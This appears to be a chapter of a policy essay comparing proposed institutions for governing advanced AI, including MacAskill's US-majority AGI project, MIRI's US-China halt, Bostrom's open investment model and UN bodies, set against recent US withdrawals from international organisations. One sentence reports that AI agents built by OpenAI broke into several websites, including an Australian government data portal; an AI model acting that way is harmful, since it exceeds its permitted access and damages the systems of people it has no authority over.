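Intelsat's members could leave on three months' notice, though they had to pay their share of existing commitments. Most international bodies allow withdrawal on similar terms, so a strong state can usually leave legally within about a year. The United States has recently withdrawn from such bodies on an unusual scale.

On 20 January 2025 President Trump signed executive orders to withdraw the United States from the World Health Organization (WHO) and the Paris climate agreement. On 4 February he ended American participation in the UN Human Rights Council and ordered the secretary of state to review every international organisation and treaty the United States had joined. In July the State Department announced that the country would leave UNESCO, the UN's cultural organisation, at the end of 2026. A presidential memorandum of 7 January 2026 listed 66 bodies for withdrawal, 31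 of them connected with the UN. For the UN bodies, it defined withdrawal as ending participation or funding as far as the law allowed.

The total overstates the change, because the list includes minor bodies such as the International Cotton Advisory Committee and the International Lead and Zinc Study Group. But it also includes the UN Framework Convention on Climate Change, which the Senate approved in 1992. The withdrawals from the WHO and the Paris agreement took effect in January 2026.

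The WHO's constitution contains no procedure for leaving. When the United States joined in 1948, Congress reserved the right to withdraw on a year's notice, provided that the country paid its dues for the current year. The United States gave the notice but left without paying the dues that the WHO said it owed for 2024 and 2025, and nobody could make it pay.

In the order on the WHO, the United States blamed the organisation for its handling of Covid-19 and for failing to show independence from the political influence of other members. It also complained that China paid far less than it did. The strongest member was objecting, as weaker states usually do, that somebody else had too much control. The complaint about money had some basis, since assessed dues depend mainly on national income and the United States also gave large voluntary sums. The United States could act on its complaint by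 leaving, while a poor country that relied on WHO vaccines and laboratories could not easily have done so.

Control does not fully explain which bodies the United States left. It stayed in the Security Council and in the IMF and the World Bank, where it has a veto over the most important decisions. But it also stayed in the International Telecommunication Union and the International Civil Aviation Organization, which were not on the January list, although it has only one vote in each, like every other member. Airlines and telephone companies need common standards, so leaving those bodies would have been harmful. This suggests that a strong state can stay in a body it does not control if the body is useful and has no good substitute.

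The withdrawals are a problem for Ikenberry's claim that democracies make the most reliable partners. Open debate lets other governments anticipate changes in American policy, but elections make those changes more frequent. The United States left the Paris agreement in 2020, rejoined in 2021 and left again in 2026. It announced its departure from UNESCO in 1983, 2017 and 2025. A foreign government deciding whether to rely on an American promise must also consider whether the next president will keep it.

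Ikenberry can reply that most of the bodies survived. The WHO cut its planned budget for 2026 and 2027 by about a fifth but kept working, and in May 2025 its remaining members adopted a pandemic preparedness agreement without the United States. Other states can therefore also have Gruber's go-it-alone power where the leading state is useful but not indispensable. But if a body was created to restrain that state, its departure would defeat the body's main purpose, however well the remaining members cooperated.

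Domestic law can make it harder for a state to leave an institution. In December 2023 Congress barred presidents from withdrawing from NATO without the approval of two-thirds of the Senate or a new act of Congress. Such a law binds a state through its own institutions, as Ikenberry recommends, and no foreign power has to enforce it. But a later Congress could repeal it, and a president could remain in the alliance while refusing to send troops.

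## Who would control the proposed institutions for AI

The most capable AI systems come from American companies, and Chinese companies are only months behind. An international body for AI would therefore have to restrain two states that could each do without it. William MacAskill of Forethought proposes giving the United States a majority in a joint project to build AGI. Researchers at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), an American organisation that campaigns against building superintelligence, want the United States and China to lead a worldwide halt. The philosopher Nick Bostrom proposes leaving development to companies and letting investors everywhere buy their shares. The UN has set up bodies open to every state, and China has proposed another.

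### Fifty-two per cent of the votes

The joint project that Forethought describes would have nine founders. The United States, Britain, Canada, Australia and New Zealand already share intelligence, and the Netherlands, Japan, South Korea and Germany supply essential parts of the chip industry. Member countries would buy shares in the project and have votes in proportion to their shares. Companies and individuals could also buy shares but could not vote.

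| Holder | Equity |
|---|---|
| United States | 52% |
| The eight other founders together | 15% |
| Reserve for countries "in good standing" | 10% |
| Open sale to other countries, companies and individuals | 23% |

A country is in good standing if it has not trained very large models without permission or attacked a member.

Most decisions need a simple majority, so the United States could make them even if every other country were opposed. Major decisions need two thirds of the votes and the agreement of two thirds of the founders. MacAskill's draft treaty lists these decisions, which include the choice of the company that builds the AI, limits on the AI's goals, the release of models, enforcement and amendments.

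Any decision not on the list is an ordinary one, including the budget, the choice of a director, and the approval that members need from the project to train a model with more than 10²⁷ calculations. The United States could therefore let a company in California train such a model and refuse a company in Germany.

The United States would have a veto on major decisions, because the other countries would have at most 48% of the votes. They could not vote to enforce the rules against it. To pass a major decision, the United States would need about 15 more percentage points of the votes and the support of five of the eight other founders. Four of those eight are its intelligence partners. If they agreed, it would need only one of the Netherlands, Japan, South Korea and Germany. Those four could then block the decision only if they all opposed it.

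Countries outside the founding group would have much less say. The nine founders would hold 67% of the equity, a third of a percentage point more than a major decision requires, so together they could pass any decision even if every other country voted against it. India has almost 18% of the world's people, but if every country were in good standing, it would receive about 0.9% of the equity from the reserve. A seat on the board requires more than 1% of the investment, so India would have to invest money to get one.

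### Shares without votes

The American share of the votes could rise without the United States buying anything. If companies bought all the equity on open sale, 23 of every 100 shares would carry no vote. MacAskill does not say whether such shares count toward the total when calculating the two-thirds threshold. The table shows the result if the charter excludes them. It also covers the case where the reserved 10% carries no votes, which is possible because countries in good standing need not be members.

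| Equity without votes | Votes remaining | American share |
|---|---|---|
| None | 100 | 52.0% |
| Reserve only | 90 | 57.8% |
| All equity on open sale | 77 | 67.5% |
| Both | 67 | 77.6% |

The United States has 52 of the 100 points of equity, so it would hold two thirds of the votes if 22 of the other points carried none, because 52 is two thirds of 78. This would happen if companies, whose shares carry no votes, bought 22 of the 23 points on sale, or only 12 if the reserve had no votes either.

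The founders' test would then be the only limit on the United States. MacAskill includes this test in his proposal but not in the draft treaty, which requires only two thirds of the votes. He probably left it out by mistake, but under the treaty as drafted, the United States, with 67.5% of the votes, could set the AI's goals and amend the treaty by itself.

Counting the companies' shares in the total would instead let the eight other founders, with 15 votes, block the United States. Only 77 votes could be cast, and a major decision would still need about 67 of them. The charter's definition of the total would therefore determine whether those eight could stop a major decision by votes or would have to rely entirely on the founders' test.

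MacAskill aims partly to prevent any single country from controlling superintelligence. He also writes that the plan would let the United States "entrench its dominance in AI", which he offers as a reason for it to join. He defends the plan by arguing that the most likely alternative is an American project in which other countries have no votes. This argument is strong for Britain or Japan, which would gain a say in major decisions, but much weaker for India or Brazil, which would accept limits on their own AI in exchange for benefits that the founders control.

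### Could four leaders turn autocratic at once?

MacAskill prefers a coalition of democracies to a single democracy partly because few democratic leaders want to be autocrats. He argues that the median leader in a group is much less likely to want this than a leader picked at random. That protects the project only when the median leader decides, and the American president, with 52% of the votes, could decide most questions against the median leader's wishes.

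MacAskill and Hadshar give each of four leaders a 20% chance of wanting autocratic control, and calculate a 0.16% chance that all four would. This calculation assumes that the leaders' wishes are independent, though they would read the same intelligence reports and face the same enemies.

Suppose instead that there is a 10% chance of a crisis, such as a war scare, in which each leader has an 80% chance of wanting autocratic control. To keep each leader's overall chance at 20%, the chance in normal times must be 13.3%. The probability that all four want it is then 0.1 × 0.8⁴ + 0.9 × 0.133⁴, or about 4.1%. That is roughly 26 times the original figure, even though each leader's overall chance is still 20%.

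The result also depends on who has to agree. The last row of the table applies the founders' test, assuming the United States already has two thirds of the votes.

| Who must want autocratic control | Independent leaders | Possible common crisis |
|---|---|---|
| American president alone (ordinary decisions) | 20% | 20% |
| Four leaders, all of them needed | 0.16% | 4.1% |
| American president and at least five of eight others | 0.2% | 7.6% |

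The crisis figures are invented, but any common cause would shift the results in the same direction. The risk also grows the longer the project lasts. If three presidents served during it, and each had an independent 20% chance of wanting autocratic control, the probability that at least one wanted it would be 49%. The founders' test is still worth having, since even 7.6% is well below 20%. But a president who wanted autocratic control might send soldiers to the data centres instead of asking the board.

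### Kill switches and divided models

Half of the project's computing power would be in the United States and half in other founding countries. Leaders of all nine founders would have access to kill switches, which MacAskill includes in case the United States tries to take over the data centres after the project has built AGI.

If each leader can use the switches alone, New Zealand can stop the whole project, which gives it far more power than its votes do. A hostile intelligence service would also have nine governments to infiltrate instead of one. Requiring several leaders to act together would reduce these dangers, but it would give the United States more time to disconnect the switches in its own buildings.

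The American consultants of 1946 could rely on a government needing months to make a bomb after it seized an atomic plant, but a government that seized a data centre with a finished AI system could use the system the same day.

MacAskill therefore also wants to divide the model weights, the numbers that make up a trained AI system. Each founder would hold an encrypted part, and two thirds of the founders would have to agree before anyone could put the parts together. The United States would need five partners, while six of the eight other founders could act without it. This is the best check in the plan, because it gives each founder an equal say regardless of equity and works without a court or an army.

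MacAskill proposes dividing the model's weights only if this is technically feasible. A model has to be readable inside the chips that run it, and engineers improving it need access for months. Dividing the weights therefore protects a stored copy better than a system in use. The company with the contract, which MacAskill suggests could be Anthropic, OpenAI or Google DeepMind, would also know how to build another model.

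American policy may rule out dividing the data centres in any case. On 20 November 2026 President Trump told reporters he would not allow American companies to build data centres abroad, according to KJZZ's *Trump touts meeting with Xi and Putin but offers few results* (2026). Such a ban may never become law, but if it did, the companies most likely to win the contract could not build the half located abroad.

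The other founders have more to bargain with before the project starts. MacAskill suggests that they form a coalition first, which could threaten to withhold chipmaking equipment, sell it to China, close their markets to American AI, or keep their citizens from working on the project. He concedes that governments are far from considering such threats today. The threats would lose much of their force once the project had its equipment. The treaty would be temporary, but the founders might not replace it until five years after AGI, when the United States could have the least reason to compromise.

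### A halt led by two powers

In *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025) argue that no government should build superintelligence yet. Their agreement would forbid training new models with more than 10²⁴ calculations and require approval and monitoring above 10²². Training DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese model from January 2025, took about four times the upper limit. People could keep using existing models, including those over the limit.

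Scher and colleagues propose an agreement governed by an Executive Council, whose first members would be the United States and China. The two countries could admit other states that have great power or special leverage over AI. Scher and colleagues keep the council small because an agreement is easier to change quickly when fewer states have to consent. They acknowledge that the arrangement reflects "underlying geopolitical realities".

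Neither member could outvote the other, so each would have a veto. China would therefore avoid the hostile majority that the Soviet Union feared under the Baruch Plan.

The United States and China would also check each other independently, and Scher and colleagues give this verification special protection. The coalition would trace chips through sales records, electricity use, intelligence and whistleblowers, and inspectors would at first have continuous access to them. An inspector sent by Beijing would not have to trust, as the UN inspectors in Iraq did, data that Washington had selected. But inspectors who report to a rival government can spy for it, and Scher and colleagues list leaks of sensitive information among the drawbacks.

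The design is weakest on punishment. The council could not order action against the United States or China unless the accused country agreed. If China caught an American company breaking the limit, it could protest, resume its own training, impose sanctions or threaten force, but it could do all of that without a council. The agreement would still help by exposing the violation early. That may be enough if both governments fear superintelligence more than they fear each other, but not if one of them thinks it can win a short race to build it.

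Scher and colleagues want every country in the agreement. They estimate that if the United States stopped alone, a Chinese company would catch up in about six months, and that if only the United States and China stopped, someone else would probably catch up within a couple of years. Countries would be offered security and access to computing for permitted uses in return for joining, and some of those that refused would face economic sanctions. If a country still tried to build advanced AI, the coalition would have to suppress the attempt.

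No government, organization or individual could keep more than the equivalent of 16 of Nvidia's H100 chips, worth about $500,000 in 2025, outside a monitored facility. A university in Brazil with a larger cluster would have to accept inspectors under rules made by a council on which Brazil had no seat. The United States and China would be subject to the same limits, which is more than the nuclear powers accept under the Non-Proliferation Treaty. But unlike Brazil, they could change the limits, so in Pettit's terms they would dominate it even if every rule they made was sensible.

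A halt would also keep the leading states in their current order. Scher and colleagues count the loss of the American lead as a disadvantage for the United States, because it could no longer extend that lead. A Chinese official could see a halt as preserving the lead, since American companies would keep the better models they had already trained. Soviet diplomats made a similar complaint about the stages of the Baruch Plan.

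Prominent Chinese experts have rejected a general slowdown in AI development. On 30 November 2026, the heads of Anthropic and OpenAI published essays urging more caution. At a forum in Hong Kong that week, Gao Wen, a member of China's national AI advisory committee, said that development mattered most and that limits should apply only to systems that might exceed their design or change their own goals. Gong Ke, who directs a Chinese institute for AI strategy, preferred rules modelled on civil aviation, with safety standards and compulsory incident reports. DonanımHaber's *Çinli uzmanlar, OpenAI ve Anthropic'in yapay zekâyı yavaşlatma çağrısına karşı çıktı* reports that the experts also favoured cooperating with the United States on safety. They were not speaking for the government, but their views suggest that Chinese support for a halt would be hard to win.

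### The American–Chinese dialogue

The United States and China have begun to talk about AI, but only about measures far more limited than a halt. China's commerce ministry said the two governments held their first AI dialogue in September 2026, during trade talks in the United States, as Global Times' *China, US hold first dialogue on AI* (2026) reports. At a summit in Washington later that month, Trump and Xi Jinping agreed to continue the dialogue and to set up a channel for reporting AI incidents.

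The United States and China even used different names for their dialogue. ChinaTechNews.com's *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes both official texts. The White House announced a "Super Intelligence (SI) Dialogue", using Trump's preferred term, while the Chinese text called it an AI dialogue. Mint's *US-China AI hotline?* reports that China's foreign ministry said it respected the American wording, but the ministry did not adopt that wording.

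An incident channel would be useful because an AI system can cause a crisis that no government intended. In 2026 AI agents built by OpenAI broke into several websites, including an Australian government data portal. In the Straits Times' *What to expect from US-China AI safety talks*, the researcher Christopher LaRoche asks how the US or China would convince the other that a similar intrusion into sensitive infrastructure was not a deliberate attack.

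The channel also needs domestic laws. Paul Triolo, a consultant on Chinese technology, said in VOA's *US, China plan AI incident channel* that each government would first have to make its own companies report serious incidents. The two governments would then have to agree on which incidents to share with each other. *中美11月人工智能对话谈什么*, by Yuyuan Tantian (玉渊谭天), a social-media account linked to China's state broadcaster, went further, calling for reporting deadlines, consequences for failing to report, a common scale of risks and a say for more countries.

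American aims were narrower. On 10 November the Treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, said he expected the two sides to exchange methods for testing advanced models before release. The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026) reports that he warned against "illusions" about the two countries' differences. Six days later the US Commerce Department restricted remote access to advanced chips, and two Chinese ministries objected.

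Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on 19 November. Xi called for cooperation to keep AI under human control, according to Global Times' *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-US relations* (2026). Trump said in a speech the same day that the United States opposed any "globalist" regulation of AI and would not allow it, according to La Nación's *Donald Trump lanza fuerte advertencia contra la regulación global*. Back in Washington the next day, he announced that he and Xi would set up "some joint guardrails, the two of us", but gave no details.

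These statements conflict less than they seem to, because Trump objected to rules made by the world, while the guardrails would come from two governments that could each refuse them. Bessent later said that the presidents had also agreed to keep humans involved in military decisions. TechRadar's *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* notes that neither government has explained how it would check this.

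The governments set the next round of the dialogue for 27 November, according to UDN's *中美人工智慧對話 登場*. It is unclear whether it took place. Relations worsened over the following days as the United States warned companies about the risks of doing business in China, and on 1 December China's commerce ministry accused it of using limits on chips and computing power to suppress Chinese AI, The Business Times' *China rejects US business-risk warning, says curbs hurt firms* reports. Trump and Xi are due to meet again at the G20 summit in Miami on 14 and 15 December, and their trade truce expires on 10 January 2027, according to Sky News Arabia's *الصين ترد على تحذير واشنطن لشركاتها قبيل قمة ميامي* (2026).

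The dialogue has not yet produced a body that could give orders to either country. Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution, an American research institute, told The Straits Times that an arms-control treaty for AI was very unlikely for the foreseeable future. The dialogue may still build the habits that a treaty would need, since both sides would have to agree on what counts as an incident before either could run MIRI's inspections.

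### Ownership without government

Bostrom (2025), in *Open Global Investment as a Governance Model for AGI*, proposes a plan that could begin without a treaty. One or more companies would develop AGI under rules set by a government, with better corporate governance and less risk that a state would seize the company. People, funds and governments around the world could buy shares. Bostrom describes the present situation as an imperfect version of this model. Anyone with a brokerage account can already buy shares in Google's parent company, for example. He does not claim great confidence in the model.

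Foreign shareholders would receive part of the company's profits and could vote for its directors, but they could not vote for the legislature that regulates it. If investors outside the United States owned 60% of an American AI company, Congress could still tax its profits, forbid it to sell to their countries, or order it to work for the army.

Owning a company does not always bring full control of it. When the Japanese company Nippon Steel bought all of U.S. Steel in 2025, it had to give the American government a "golden share" to get approval. The share carries a veto over decisions such as moving the headquarters or sending production abroad. The British government owned about 44% of the Suez Canal Company when Egypt nationalised it in 1956. Shareholders eventually received compensation but did not regain control of the canal.

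Shareholders may not control the company either. Mark Zuckerberg has about 60% of the votes at Meta with less than 15% of its shares, because his shares carry extra votes. Stronger corporate governance rules could prohibit such shares, though founders who benefit from them would resist.

How much a country can invest also depends on its savings rather than its population. Norway's state fund owns about 1.5% of the world's listed shares, while Norway has less than 0.1% of the world's people. Malawi's government would have to find the money before it could buy a similar stake. Open investment could therefore spread the gains from AGI among rich countries and leave the poorest with very little, unless somebody gave them shares.

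The plan has an advantage over a state project, because a company and its government can restrain each other. A president who wanted to misuse the system would need executives and engineers to cooperate, and executives who wanted to misuse it would have to get past regulators. Foreign owners would also give the host government a reason to behave well, since seizing their shares would scare off other investors. That incentive is strong while the country needs foreign money, but it would weaken if AGI made the country rich enough to do without it.

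### Bodies open to every state

Most governments would have little say under any of these plans. A UN advisory body reported in 2024 that 118 countries, mostly developing ones, took part in none of seven prominent international AI governance initiatives, and that only seven countries took part in all of them. In July 2025 the leaders of the BRICS group, which includes Brazil, India and South Africa as well as China and Russia, called for AI governance centred on the UN and for developing countries to have access to the technology.

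Their objection to control by a few powers would apply even if those powers behaved well. An AI system that failed in a Kenyan hospital would harm Kenyans wherever its makers lived, yet Kenya would have no vote in MIRI's council and almost none in MacAskill's project. One reply is that Kenya can neither build the most dangerous systems nor stop those who do, so giving it a vote would not make anyone safer. That may justify letting the leading states negotiate technical limits first, but it is a poor reason to let them decide alone who receives the benefits.

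In August 2025 the UN General Assembly created a scientific panel on AI and a yearly Global Dialogue for all governments. The panel has forty experts who serve as individuals, with no more than two from any country. It summarises research but cannot inspect data centres, set limits or punish anyone. The United States could not control the panel by votes and would gain little if it could.

The United States opposed the panel anyway. At the Security Council in September 2025, Michael Kratsios, the White House science adviser, rejected all efforts by international bodies "to assert centralized control and global governance of AI". When the General Assembly appointed the panel's members in February 2026, 117 countries voted in favour and only the United States and Paraguay voted against. The American delegate called the panel an overreach of the UN's mandate.

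The American government also worries about China. In its AI Action Plan of July 2025, it complained that some international bodies had promoted burdensome regulation, and that Chinese companies had tried to shape standards for facial recognition and surveillance. In a body where each state has one vote, governments without an AI industry could also restrict American companies without bearing the cost. These are serious objections to a UN agency with binding power, but weak ones to a panel that can only publish reports.

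China presents itself as the defender of excluded countries. In its Global AI Governance Initiative of 2023, it opposes exclusive groups and technological monopolies, and claims that all countries have an equal right to develop AI, whatever their size or social system. In September 2026 a reporter asked the foreign ministry whether China's dialogue with the United States was a sufficient framework for the world. The spokesman answered that the UN should be the main channel, according to Xinhua's *China is willing to maintain exchanges with U.S. through inter-governmental dialogue* (2026).

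China's case is strongest against MacAskill's project. China could join only later, and if it built its own large models instead, the project would cut it off from AI-related trade. MacAskill leaves China out of the founding group because he assumes the United States would not accept it, and he keeps Taiwan out to make Chinese membership easier. A Chinese official could fairly answer that the project gives China little reason to stop training models, since China did not write the rules and the largest member already restricts China's access to chips. China also has an interest in making this argument because it wants the chips.

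China's own proposal raises the same question about China. In July 2025 Premier Li Qiang proposed a World AI Cooperation Organization and suggested Shanghai as its headquarters. He warned that AI might become an "exclusive game" for a few countries and companies, but he did not propose voting rules in his speech. Even with equal votes, a headquarters in Shanghai would give Chinese officials the same kind of daily access American officials have to the IMF in Washington. Members that relied on Chinese models and training would also find it hard to disagree with China. Developing countries could reduce this risk by insisting on staff from many countries, or by joining both Chinese and American programmes and depending on neither.

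MacAskill grants that a UN-led project would be more legitimate than the one he proposes. He rejects it as less feasible, because it would require more concessions to authoritarian governments and might stall in the Security Council. A universal body that relied on the Council could not restrain the United States or China, since either could veto its decisions.

### The designs compared

The table applies the five working questions to the most powerful participants in each design. It leaves out the World AI Cooperation Organization because Li's proposal does not cover most of those questions.

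| Question | MacAskill's project | MIRI's halt | Bostrom's open investment | UN panel and dialogue |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Can one member block decisions? | Yes, the United States | Yes, the United States and China | Yes, the host government, by law | No, but any state can ignore the results |
| Can it carry its own proposals? | Ordinary ones alone; major ones with other founders, if the treaty includes their test | Only if the other power agrees | Yes, the host government can set the rules | No |
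| Does it hold the plants, staff and secrets? | Half the data centres and probably the contractor | Each power keeps its own, under inspection | Nearly all are in the host country | The panel has none; American and Chinese companies have most |
| Can others punish it? | Not by vote; perhaps with kill switches or by withholding chips | Only the other power could do much | Investors can sell or sue, with little effect on policy | No |
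| Can it leave more cheaply than others? | Yes | Yes, compared with smaller states | It can change its own laws instead | Yes, at almost no cost |
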